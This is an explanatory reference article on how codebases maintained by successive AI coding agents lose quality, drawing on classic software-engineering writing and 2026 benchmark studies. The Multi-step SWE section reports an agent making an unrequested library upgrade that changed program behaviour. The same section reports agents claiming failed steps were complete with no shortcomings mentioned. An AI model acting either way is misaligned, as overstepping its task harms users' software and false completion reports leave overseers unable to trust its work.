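# How codebases maintained by successive AI coding agents lose quality, and how they can be kept checkable

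## Why a new agent or model starts without the project's history

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. Software teams use coding agents to change a repository, which contains a project's files and the history of their changes. Over a year, hundreds of separate agent runs may alter the same code, and the company behind the model may release several new versions of it. None of these runs starts with the experience of the earlier ones. Teams of human programmers have a related problem when colleagues leave, and computer scientists described it decades before coding agents existed.

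### How a coding agent works

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two well-known coding agents, each combine a model with a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, standing instructions and limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex. The harness adds the user's request to a prompt that already contains general instructions, a list of tools, the permissions in force and the name of the current folder. The model then produces either a message for the user, which ends the cycle, or a request for a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. For a request such as "fix the failing tests", Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence: run the tests, read the errors, search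 for the relevant files, read them, edit the code, and run the tests again.

An agent's knowledge of a particular job is in its context, the text that the harness sends to the model. Context has a maximum size, called the context window. When a long job comes close to this limit, the harness compacts the conversation, replacing it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear at this point, so an agent can lose information while it is still working.

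A session is one run of an agent. In Claude Code, a new session starts with a fresh context window, without the conversation from previous sessions. Claude Code does load CLAUDE.md, a file in which a team keeps standing instructions, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes (whichever comes first) of a file of notes that the agent has saved for itself. It also saves a transcript of each session on the user's machine, which the user can use to reopen that session. But the transcripts are stored outside the repository, so a colleague who downloads the project does not get them.

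### What the next session finds

Suppose an online shop's program sends its orders to an outside warehouse. The warehouse's system sometimes accepts an order but replies with an error, so the program sends the order again and the customer gets two parcels. An agent works this out in a long session. It first tries asking the warehouse whether an order has arrived, but drops the idea because the answer lags by ten minutes. It then adds a check that stops the program from sending any order number that went out in the last fifteen minutes. It saves the change as a commit, a recorded set of edits with a short message, and writes "Fix order sync" as the message. The project's tests, small programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected one, use a stand-in warehouse that never replies with a false error.

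Some months later, a new session is asked to simplify the order code. The database already guarantees that no two orders share a number, so the check looks redundant. The agent deletes it, all the tests pass, and double parcels start going out again. If a third agent gets the complaint, it may well start by asking the warehouse whether the order has arrived.

The code, the tests, the commit message and any documents remained after the first session, but the reason for the check and the option the agent had tried and rejected were lost. Nobody had written down the requirement that one order means one parcel. Version control, which stores the commits, would let anyone restore the deleted lines in seconds, but only someone who knew why they mattered would do so. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, similarly observes that coding agents repeat known mistakes across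 sessions even though the material they work on already has a complete history from which any earlier state can be restored.

*Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026) says the missing reasons are in transcripts that "vanish with the session". Some tools do save transcripts to disk, but saved transcripts are hard to search. The paper measures search by mean reciprocal rank, a score that is 1 if the right passage always comes first in the results and 0.5 if it always comes second. Its best method scored about 0.31, roughly 60 times the score of a plain text search through raw transcripts, which puts plain search at about 0.005. These figures come from the developers of a rival method, so they may understate how well plain search works. Even so, a successor with the old transcripts and only keyword search will rarely find the passage about the warehouse.

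### The older account

Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers form while writing the program, and that the text is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has the theory of an activity can carry it out, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program know which part of the world each piece of code corresponds to and why the piece is as it is, and they can see how a new demand fits what is already there. Naur thought that no document could carry all of this, because fitting in a new demand requires seeing what it resembles. He compared that to recognising a face or a tune, for which nobody can write out the criteria.

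His main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group A had built one that worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language and a different computer, and got the full documentation, the annotated code and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed patches that did not use the compiler's existing facilities, even though the documentation discussed them at length. The patches would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A saw this at once and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over the compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

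Group B had the documents and was motivated to use them, so this is a harder case than the shop's missing comment. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program goes on running, and that rebuilding the theory from the documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He preferred to discard the old program text and let the new team solve the problem afresh. His evidence is thin, though, since it consists of two cases that he had lived through or heard about from people involved.

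In his 1994 lecture *Software Aging*, Parnas called the same damage "ignorant surgery". A program's designer usually has a simple concept in mind. People who do not know that concept make changes that break it, and anyone trying to understand the program must then know both the original rules and the exceptions. After many such changes, the original designers no longer understand the program, and the people who changed it never did. Maintainers who are short of time also do not update the documentation, so it becomes less accurate and the next change becomes even harder.

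Parnas and Naur disagree strongly about the remedy. Parnas wanted precise documents in mathematical notation, reviews by people responsible for the product's long-term future, and a rule that undocumented work does not count as done. He also described asking an undergraduate to document a piece of software that had stopped working after its author had left the country. Reading it systematically led the student to suggest some changes, and the software worked again. One anecdote does not refute Naur, who allowed that a new team might build a different theory with great effort. Still, the student achieved a kind of revival without the author's help, which is what a new agent has to attempt every time.

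Manny Lehman, who studied how large programs change across releases, gave a reason for decline that applies even if no one leaves the project. The second of his five laws, as formulated in *On Understanding Laws, Evolution, and Conservation in the Large-Program Life Cycle* (Lehman, 1979), is that a program under continuous change grows more complex, and its structure deteriorates, unless someone works to prevent it. The first law is that a program in use must keep changing or become less and less useful. *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, 1980) traced this need for change to the relationship between programs and the environments in which they run.

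Lehman's second law rests on how people set goals for a change. They choose benefits they can see or measure, such as a new function, a speed or a delivery date. Maintaining the structure is rarely a goal because it only prevents deterioration and brings no visible benefit, so each change leaves the structure slightly worse. An agent told to "add this feature and make the tests pass" has the same problem, and would have it even with perfect memory. Lehman based his laws on about eight programs and expected that the laws might need revision. Later tests on other systems have given them mixed support, partly because "complexity" is hard to define. The argument about goals is more convincing than the claim that these patterns are laws.

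The comparison with debt comes from Cunningham (1992), *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, an experience report on WyCash+, a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities. Cunningham wrote that "shipping first time code is like going into debt". A little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Otherwise, the time spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest, and enough debt can bring an entire organisation to a standstill. In a later talk, transcribed as *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham described the debt as the gap between the program and what the team had since learned about its subject. On that reading, the code needs rewriting because somebody has learned something. Agents that each start afresh may never notice that the program lags behind what earlier sessions found out, so later sessions keep losing time to the outdated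 code.

### Where agents differ from departing staff

When an agent's session ends, anything that was never written to a file is lost, just as it is when an employee leaves. The two situations are otherwise only loosely similar.

An agent can read a project far faster than a new employee can. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) compared agents over a series of requirements. Some had no information about their earlier turns, while others had a short note of which functions (named pieces of code that other code can call) existed and where. Agents without the note opened 27.7 files per turn, against 13.5 for agents with it. They also reused more of the code already in the repository, at a rate of 58.9 percent against 50.5 percent. Agents with the note relied on it and looked around less, so they missed code that it did not cover. Rereading can therefore substitute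 for memory when an agent needs to find out what code exists, and a partial record can do some harm. But an agent could read every line of the shop's repository without learning about the false errors from the warehouse, because they are not recorded in any file there.

Agents are also replaced much more often than employees. An employee may stay for years, and a good employer arranges an overlap with the successor. Naur considered that overlap essential, because newcomers acquire a program's theory by working alongside people who have it. Agent sessions normally have no overlap, so the people on the team have to fill the role of group A. *Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that teams must continually remind their agents of design decisions and step in when the work goes wrong. This works as long as somebody on the team has the theory. The paper calls the gradual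 loss of that understanding "comprehension debt." If nobody on the team has it any more, the program is dead by Naur's definition, even if agents still change it every day.

Lehman observed that the rate of work on a large program stayed roughly constant over long periods, partly because no organisation can hire or retrain a workforce overnight. Coding agents remove that limit, since a team can start fifty sessions in a morning.

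Several groups are trying to record the part of a project's history that gets lost. *PROJECTMEM* (2026), for example, keeps a running log of issues, attempts, fixes and decisions, which an agent consults before it edits. The evaluation uses artificial workloads to test whether the log fills up as intended and whether the lookup has low enough overhead to run before every edit. Neither result shows whether an agent with such a log would leave the shop's odd check alone.

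### Three causes of decline

If a codebase gets worse over a year of agent work, there are at least three possible causes, each with its own remedy.

One possible cause is missing context: the agent lacked a fact that an earlier session or a person had. Running the same model on the same code and task, with and without the fact, tests for this. In the shop's case, a single comment about the false errors would supply the fact. If agents keep the check when the comment is there and delete it when it is not, missing context was the cause. If they delete the check despite the comment, the result is harder to interpret, because the comment may have been badly written, or Naur may be right that some understanding cannot be put into comments.

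Inherited defects are flaws in the code the agent starts from. Suppose the check miscounts the fifteen minutes when the clocks go back in autumn, and a later agent copies it into the code for returned goods. Knowing why the check exists would not have prevented this. Measuring the effect of an inherited defect requires giving the same model the same information and task on two versions of the code, one with the flaw and one without. Sometimes a test of earlier work fails before the new agent has edited anything, which is plainer evidence. Cunningham's debt also counts as an inherited defect, even though indebted code may pass every test and harm the project by making later changes slower and riskier.

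The third possibility is a change in model behaviour. A newer model may handle the same code and instructions differently, for instance by tidying away things the older model left alone. An experiment can detect this by keeping the repository, notes and task fixed, swapping the model, and repeating the runs enough times to distinguish a difference between models from the variation between runs of a single model. Bolin notes that Codex comes with separate built-in instructions for particular models, so switching models may also change the instructions. The experiment has to hold those fixed too, or else it measures the combined effect of the model and its instructions.

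In a live project, the causes contribute to one another. For example, an agent may delete code because the reason for it is missing, and the next agent inherits the resulting defect. A rise in faults in the month after a model upgrade therefore does not by itself show which cause was responsible.

### Small failure rates over many changes

This reference defines codebase trustworthiness as how far one can rely on the code to do what it should without rereading all of it. This is not an established measure. Trustworthiness differs from correctness because it also depends on the evidence around the code, such as tests and records. Before the deletion, the shop's order code was correct, but nobody could rely on it to stay correct through the next change, because no test or record protected the check.

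The chance that a codebase stays undamaged also depends on the number of changes. If each change has probability p of breaking nothing, and the changes are independent, the probability that n changes all break nothing is p^n. For 100 changes, this is 0.37 when p = 0.99 and 0.13 when p = 0.98. Even at p = 0.99, an agent is slightly more likely than not to have broken something after 69 changes. For a 90% chance that 100 changes break nothing, p must be about 0.999.

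The formula p^n assumes that changes succeed or fail independently, which is probably untrue of real projects. If each change makes the structure a little worse, as Lehman argued, p falls over time and the true figure is lower than p^n. Experiments in which agents extend one program over many steps have measured declines of this general kind. The formula also counts every break, even one that somebody repairs the same day. If tests or reviewers catch nine out of ten breaks before they enter the codebase, a failure rate of 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 1,000, and the chance that 100 changes leave no lasting damage rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

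## Agents that extend a program over many steps

Researchers usually test coding agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. In most benchmarks, every task starts from a clean copy of a project, so an agent never has to build on its own earlier code. In 2026, several groups published benchmarks that keep the agent's code from one task to the next. Most of these groups found that results got worse as the work accumulated. It is harder to tell how much of the decline comes from damaged code and how much from later tasks being more difficult.

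### A program built in stages

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints in the May 2026 revision. At the first checkpoint of a problem, the agent gets a written specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, a fresh session of the same model gets a new specification and the folder as the previous session left it. The experimenters delete the conversation, command history and all other session data between checkpoints. The agent does not know what the next specification will ask for and is not told how to organise the code. The experimenters score the result with tests the agent never sees.

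One of the problems, code_search, is to write a program that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the program only has to find exact text and simple text patterns in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds patterns that match the structure of code, with placeholders for any single element. The fourth adds more selective rules and automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

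A programmer who expected more languages would keep all Python-specific code in one replaceable part. An agent that writes the Python handling straight into the search loop can pass the same tests at the first checkpoint, but a later session has to rewrite that loop or work around it. In one solution, most of the program's decisions were in a single 117-line function by the fifth checkpoint, with a branch for each kind of rule.

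Orlanski and colleagues never replace the agent's code with a model solution between checkpoints, because the agent would then no longer have to deal with problems caused by its earlier decisions. As with the online shop in the previous section, the agent starts each new session with the existing code but not the conversation that produced it.

### How to measure erosion and verbosity

Tests can show that a program works, but not whether the next change will be easy, so Orlanski and colleagues added two measures of how the code is written.

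The first, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function. A function without any decisions has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop adds one. Each function f gets a mass that combines its complexity with its source lines of code (SLOC):

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

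Erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) ÷ (total mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has three functions. One has complexity 20 and 100 lines, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. The other two each have complexity 5 and 25 lines, so each has a mass of 5 × √25 = 25. Only the first function exceeds the complexity limit of 10, so erosion is its share of the total mass, 200/250 = 0.8. If the next session adds five branches and 44 lines to that function, its mass grows to 25 × √144 = 300 and erosion rises to 300/350, about 0.86. If the session instead splits the function into four smaller ones of complexity 6, erosion drops to zero.

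Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or copied:

Verbosity = (lines that a rule flags or that duplicate other code) ÷ (all lines)

A line that is both flagged and copied counts once. If a 200-line program has 50 flagged lines and 40 copied lines, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is (50 + 40 − 10)/200 = 0.4. The 137 rules flag habits such as checking needlessly for an empty list or naming a value that the program uses only once.

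### Fifteen models on the same problems

None of the 15 models completed a whole problem without failing a test. Under the strict count, a checkpoint is solved only if the program passes every test for it and for all earlier checkpoints. GPT 5.5 did best, solving 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%). Its rate rises to 28.1% when tests from earlier checkpoints are ignored, so at about 26 checkpoints the program passed the new tests but failed at least one older test. Some of these may be inherited test failures, meaning that the older test already failed when the session began. Others may be regressions, meaning that the session broke something that had worked. The two rates do not distinguish between them.

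A looser measure counts only the core tests, which check behaviour that the specification explicitly states or shows. Opus 4.6 has the highest score on this measure at 67.3%, followed by GPT 5.5 at 66.8%. Across all models, the score fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the average cost of a checkpoint grew 2.2 times.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average program began with 3.6 highly complex functions and ended with 23.7. In a problem called forge, Opus 4.7 first wrote a main function with 38 lines and a complexity of 13. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The first version used a standard library to read command-line options, but the last used its own code, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

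Most of the growth in verbosity came from copying. Duplicated structure rose by 96% over the runs, while the density of lines that broke one of the rules rose by only 0.3%.

Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.018) between the erosion of the code at one checkpoint and the pass rate at the next. The correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was 0.167. Changing the complexity limit to 8 or 12, or weighting size differently, made little difference. The number of lines predicted both outcomes better, with correlations of −0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for cost. Erosion may still matter over hundreds of changes, or to a person who has to read the code. Within three to eight checkpoints, though, there is only weak evidence that it causes the extra work Cunningham compared to interest on a debt.

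Neither measure detects security vulnerabilities, and Orlanski and colleagues cite work in which overall complexity falls while vulnerabilities increase. As part of the evidence that refinement introduces defects that tests miss, they also cite *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), which is about preventing hidden security losses when a model repeatedly refines code. A program could therefore become less secure while its test results and erosion score stay steady.

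### Comparison with human repositories

To check whether human projects erode as fast as agent-written ones, Orlanski and colleagues applied both measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, and sampled up to 30 commits from each. In the table below, a step is a checkpoint for agents and a sampled commit for the repositories. The repositories' growth figures are medians.

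| | Agent programs | Human repositories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share with rising erosion | 77% | 53% |

Only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the average agent program, and popular projects scored about the same as obscure ones. Verbosity increased in 68% of the repositories with enough history to judge, not far below the 75.5% for agents, and the main difference was how fast it grew.

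The gap in level is wide, but the exact ratios should be treated with some caution. The rules behind the verbosity score are based partly on bad habits the experimenters had seen in agents' code, so agents were likely to do worse on them. The growth rates are also hard to compare, because the agents' programs were new and small. One commit to a large, mature framework changes a much smaller share of the code than a new feature does in a program of a few hundred lines. Duplication is sometimes deliberate, too. The widely used transformers library has a verbosity of 0.451, above the agents' mean, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

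### Asking for better code

In the main runs, Orlanski and colleagues prompted the agent to write a program that "100% solves the specification" and didn't mention quality. They also tried two other prompts on three GPT models. An "anti-slop" prompt listed things to avoid, such as oversized functions, deep nesting and needless error handling. A "plan-first" prompt instructed the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it, and then refactor (restructure the code without changing what it does).

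Both prompts produced cleaner code from the start. With GPT 5.5, mean erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 under the anti-slop prompt and to 0.29 under the plan-first prompt. Mean verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21 and 0.25, respectively. But quality still declined from checkpoint to checkpoint at about the same rate as without the prompts. The one exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, which produced better code at the last checkpoint than at the first.

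Starting with less erosion still helps. At the agents' average rate, a reduction of 0.28 equals more than ten checkpoints of growth in erosion, and no problem in the benchmark is that long. In a repository that goes through hundreds of changes, the advantage would not last.

The cleaner code did not pass more tests. For GPT 5.5, the strict solve rate dropped from 14.8% to 9.2% with the anti-slop prompt and to 8.2% with the plan-first prompt. The core rate barely changed with the plan-first prompt. Each of these figures comes from a single run, so part of the drop may be due to chance. Both prompts also raised costs, by 12.1% on average.

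The wording of the anti-slop prompt may have limited its effect. From the second checkpoint on, it told the agent to "focus only on adding in the new features", which does little to encourage repairs to existing code. The wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the plan-first prompt called for refactoring at every checkpoint and did not stop the decline either.

### Newer versions of the same model

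SlopCodeBench also includes several generations from OpenAI and Anthropic, all with the plain prompt.

| Model | Harness version | Strict solve rate | Erosion | Verbosity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | Codex 0.93.0 | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Codex 0.98.0 | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | Codex 0.110.0 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | Codex 0.124.0 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
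| Opus 4.5 | Claude Code 2.0.51 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Opus 4.6 | Claude Code 2.1.32 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | Claude Code 2.1.111 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Erosion fell with every new GPT version and rose with every new Opus version, so a model upgrade can lower or raise it. The rise for Opus is smaller than the fall for GPT, and it is small compared with the spread between individual checkpoints, which has a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.20.

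The harness changed along with the model, so the table compares combinations of the two. Other runs suggest that the harness is not the main reason for the differences in erosion. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 had an erosion of 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72 in three harnesses, even though its core solve rate varied from 29.6% to 39.8%.

This is only indirect evidence about changed model behaviour, because a single model wrote each program from beginning to end. The averages describe projects written entirely by GPT 5.5, whereas a team that upgrades halfway has GPT 5.5 continue a program that an older model wrote.

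### Changes to existing projects

Most professional programming changes software that already exists. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this kind of work, using 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python repositories. The two versions in each pair are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. Agents start from the older version and have at most 20 rounds to make the newer version's tests pass. They choose their own changes rather than replaying the original commits.

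Two agents, normally running the same model, share the work. In each round, an "architect" reads the failing tests and the code and writes at most five requirements. A "programmer" then edits the code to meet them. Afterwards, an external system runs the tests, and the next round begins from the edited code.

The score for a round depends on how many tests pass. Let n be the number that pass now, n₀ the number that passed at the start and n* the number that pass in the real newer version. The normalised change a is then

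a = (n − n₀) ÷ (n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀, and a = (n − n₀) ÷ n₀ if it is lower.

If 80 tests pass at the start and 100 in the newer version, an agent that reaches 90 scores 0.5, and one that drops to 60 scores −0.25. Chen and colleagues combine the rounds into a weighted average called EvoScore:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ ÷ Σ γⁱ

With γ = 1, every round counts equally. A larger γ gives later rounds more weight, on the theory that well-built code stays easy to change. For three rounds with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, EvoScore is 0.47 at γ = 1 and 0.41 at γ = 2, because the low score in the last round gets more weight.

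The zero-regression rate is the share of tasks in which no passing test ever starts to fail. Among 20 models from eight providers, most had a rate below 0.25, and only two, both Claude Opus models, exceeded 0.5. If a run used all 20 rounds and the rounds were independent, a rate of 0.25 would mean that about 93% of rounds broke nothing. Short evaluations give little warning of the problem because 93% seems respectable for a single change.

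The rate is a strict measure, since it counts a break even if the agents repair it in the next round. The experiment also did not let either agent run tests. In ordinary use, a coding agent runs the tests before it finishes and can catch many of its mistakes. The low rates show how often models misjudge the effects of an edit from reading alone, and they probably understate how well an agent with a good test suite would do.

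For 12 of the 20 models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models dealt with easy requirements first and then resorted to trial and error on the hard ones. If so, the trend is weak evidence of damage to the code. EvoScore would have the same problem, because giving later rounds more weight would also give harder work more weight.

Within each provider, newer models always had a higher EvoScore. Erosion could still rise in the Opus series because EvoScore counts passing tests, whereas erosion describes structure. When the agents solved a task, most of the 20 models followed surface conventions such as naming and line length better than the human programmers had, but all 20 did worse on the maintainability index, a combined measure that takes complexity into account. Their changes were also shorter than the human ones. Short changes can still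 lead to bloated programs like those in SlopCodeBench, because the smallest edit that satisfies a new requirement is often one more branch in an existing function. Lehman's argument about goals predicts this behaviour from anyone whose only task is to deliver the next feature.

### Hard tasks or damaged code

The newest models still have trouble with long sequences. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine of them on 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, with a limit of two to four hours per step. One task is to build an interpreter for the programming language Lua and bring it from version 5.1 to 5.5, one version at a time. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of all steps, but it completed only 18.5% of its runs without a failed step. Of the 69 tasks, 38 were never completed by any model.

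If steps succeeded independently, a pass rate of 56.8% would mean that only 6% of runs completed even the shortest tasks, which have five steps. The actual figure is three times that, because successes and failures cluster. A step passed 70.2% of the time when the previous step had passed, but only 14.1% of the time when it had failed. The formula pⁿ from the previous section can therefore underestimate success as well as overestimate it.

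Damaged code could explain the clusters of failures, because most steps retest earlier behaviour and an unrepaired fault keeps causing failures. But failures would cluster even if every step started from perfect code, because some tasks are hard throughout and the two percentages pool strong models with weak ones. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they would need runs in which each step starts from a reference solution to tell accumulated errors from difficult steps.

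Individual sessions do show agents carrying over defects from earlier code. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation called for 0, but accepted the result because the previous release did the same. In another, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked to, which changed how the program handled two web requests. In a different run, an agent made the same upgrade, compared the program with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the change.

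Agents' reports on their work were a poor guide for whoever came next. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no shortcoming. Across all nine models, 57% of steps with such a report had failed, compared with 65% of all steps. Reports from Claude Opus 5.5 were more informative, as 26% of its steps with such a report had failed, compared with 43% of all its steps.

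In *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026) introduce a framework called SWE-STEP and use it to test agents on 963 pull requests (proposed changes that a team reviews before merging) from six Python repositories. They found that tests on isolated tasks overestimate agents' performance by up to 20 percentage points because they don't show the effects of earlier mistakes. The agents also added more complexity and technical debt than human developers did, even when the agents' code passed the tests.

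*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first called EvoClaw, reports a larger gap. It divides the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of commits with a common purpose. An agent starts each milestone either from the project's correct code (the isolated setting) or from the code it has produced so far (the continuous setting). Scores were above 80% in the isolated setting and at most 38.03% in the continuous one. On the scikit-learn library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Since the milestones are the same in both settings, their difficulty alone cannot explain the drop.

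The score combines recall, the share of required new tests that the agent gets to pass, with precision, which falls as the agent breaks old tests:

Precision = (fixed tests + 1) ÷ (fixed tests + broken tests + 1)

Score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. If an agent passes all 17 new tests but breaks 62 (1%) of the old ones, precision is 18/80 = 0.225 and the score is only 0.37. A single fault in code that many tests use can break that many. A program that scores 38% may therefore still mostly work.

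Over the continuous runs, agents kept adding functions at a nearly steady pace, while cumulative precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues traced individual failures through the runs of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that most failures in later milestones were inherited from earlier ones or were tests that could no longer run. The best model's resolve rate, the share of milestones after which every required test passed, was 13.37%.

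The isolated scores may slightly overstate the agents' ability. While preparing the benchmark, annotators let a strong agent attempt each milestone in isolation and added missing information to the specification where the agent failed. After several rounds, state-of-the-art models typically reached 80% to 90%. A specification that suffices for the project's own code may omit something an agent needs when its code is structured differently, although the annotators also did trial runs in the continuous setting to find such gaps.

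The two settings also differed in memory. In a continuous run, the agent kept one conversation through all milestones, which the harness compacted when it grew too long. This helped at first, and midway through a run the agents needed about 17% fewer turns than in isolation because they already knew the project. Performance still collapsed, so inherited defects can severely reduce performance even when the agent remembers much of its earlier work. Paired experiments that give the same agent two versions of one codebase test the effect of inherited defects more directly.

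The effect of missing context remains largely untested in these benchmarks. Every SlopCodeBench session starts without the earlier conversation, while each continuous SWE-Milestone run keeps it in compacted form. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scores, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of losing the conversation. Measuring that would require two sets of runs on the same inherited code, one with a record of the earlier decisions and one without.

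## The same task on agent-written and on human-written code

In a paired experiment, one agent attempts the same task twice, once on human-written code and once on agent-written code, and the same tests score both attempts. Only the starting code differs, so any difference in scores beyond chance comes from that code.

The result is a paired difference. Each attempt scores 1 if the required tests pass and 0 if they do not:

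Δ = average of (score on agent-written code − score on human-written code)

Suppose an agent tries 100 tasks on both the human-written and agent-written versions of the code. It solves 40 on both versions, 12 only on the human-written code and 6 only on the agent-written code. Its resolve rates are 52% and 46%, so Δ is −6 percentage points. The six tasks it solves only on the agent-written code suggest that chance may affect the results, because an agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time on identical code.

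### Turning one benchmark task into two

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison with a framework called CodeThread. They started from ordinary benchmark tasks. Each task has a project with a bug or a missing feature, a description of the change to make, and two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail until someone makes the change. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after it, and check that the project's existing features still work.

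Suppose a benchmark task asks for a fix to a function that reads dates from text but gets leap years wrong. CodeThread empties the function, leaving only its name and parameters. A language model describes what the original did, and an agent writes a replacement from that description. The replacement must pass all the pass-to-pass tests and fail all the fail-to-pass tests, so as far as the tests show, it does what the original did, including the leap-year mistake. The agent then attempts the leap-year fix on the developers' original function in the HA condition (human, then agent) and on the replacement in the AA condition (agent, then agent).

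The filter excludes both good and bad agent code. If the replacement happens to get leap years right, the experiment drops the task, even though the agent's code was better than the developers'. It also drops replacements that break existing tests, which are some of the agents' worst work. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks, between 186 and 233 of the 441 suitable tasks remained, depending on the model.

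Four models, all using the SWE-agent harness, tried each task once per condition. The table shows the change in resolve rate from HA to AA, in percentage points, for the 406 tasks that remained for all four models.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (99 tasks) | SWE-bench Multilingual (32) | SWE-bench Pro (259) | FeatBench (16) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −5.1 | −3.1 | −7.7 | +6.2 |
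| GPT-5 | −1.0 | +3.1 | +0.8 | −12.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | −3.0 | −3.1 | −13.1 | −6.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −6.1 | −3.1 | −6.9 | 0.0 |

The largest drop, 13.1 points, is on SWE-bench Pro, where tasks need longer edits across several files. Three scores rose and one did not change, but each gain amounts to only one or two tasks. Claude gained one task on FeatBench, where each task is worth about 6 points, and GPT-5 gained one on Multilingual and two on Pro. GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench is also only two tasks.

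Based on task counts calculated from the percentages, Claude and MiniMax each solved 25 fewer of the 406 tasks on agent-written code than on human-written code, and GLM solved 39 fewer. GPT-5 solved 187 on both versions. Averaged over the four models, the solve rate fell by about 5.5 percentage points. Each model built on code it had written itself to replace the human code, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 writes code that is easier to build on or is better at working with awkward code.

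Patel and colleagues also found that the average drop was 4.1 points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring.

### What predicts a failure on agent-written code

The two conditions gave different outcomes in 454 cases when tasks that remained for only some of the models are included. In 292 of these (64.3%), the agent succeeded only on the human-written code, and in 162 only on the agent-written code. If authorship made no difference, the split would be about 227 each way, with a standard deviation of about 11. The cases are not fully independent, because the same task can appear once per model, but chance is still unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

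To see what distinguished the two groups, Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes that has nothing to do with regressions in software. They had complete data for 405 cases. If p is the probability that the human-written version was the one that succeeded, then

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the case, such as how much more complex the agent's replacement was than the original. A feature's odds ratio, e^β, is the factor by which the odds p ÷ (1 − p) change when the feature goes up by one unit. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature has no effect on the odds.

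The usual measures of messy code had little predictive value. For the replacement functions, the odds ratios of two complexity measures and two size measures were all between 0.92 and 1.03, and none differed reliably from 1. The clearest predictor in the agent's first step was a change in how the code checked its input or handled errors, with an odds ratio of 1.83 (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, if the odds in favour of the human-written version are 1.5 to 1 (60%) without such a change, they are about 2.7 to 1 (73%) with one.

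Two other features reliably favoured the human-written version. The odds ratio was 1.88 when the agent added more lines in the second step on its own code than on the human code, although the extra lines may be a symptom of the agent's difficulty and not the cause. The odds ratio for easier tasks was 1.42.

The model as a whole fits poorly. Its McFadden R², which compares its log-likelihood with that of a baseline without features, is

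R² = 1 − ln L(model) ÷ ln L(baseline) = 0.069

The features therefore improve the fit by only about 7%, and most of what decided these cases remains unexplained.

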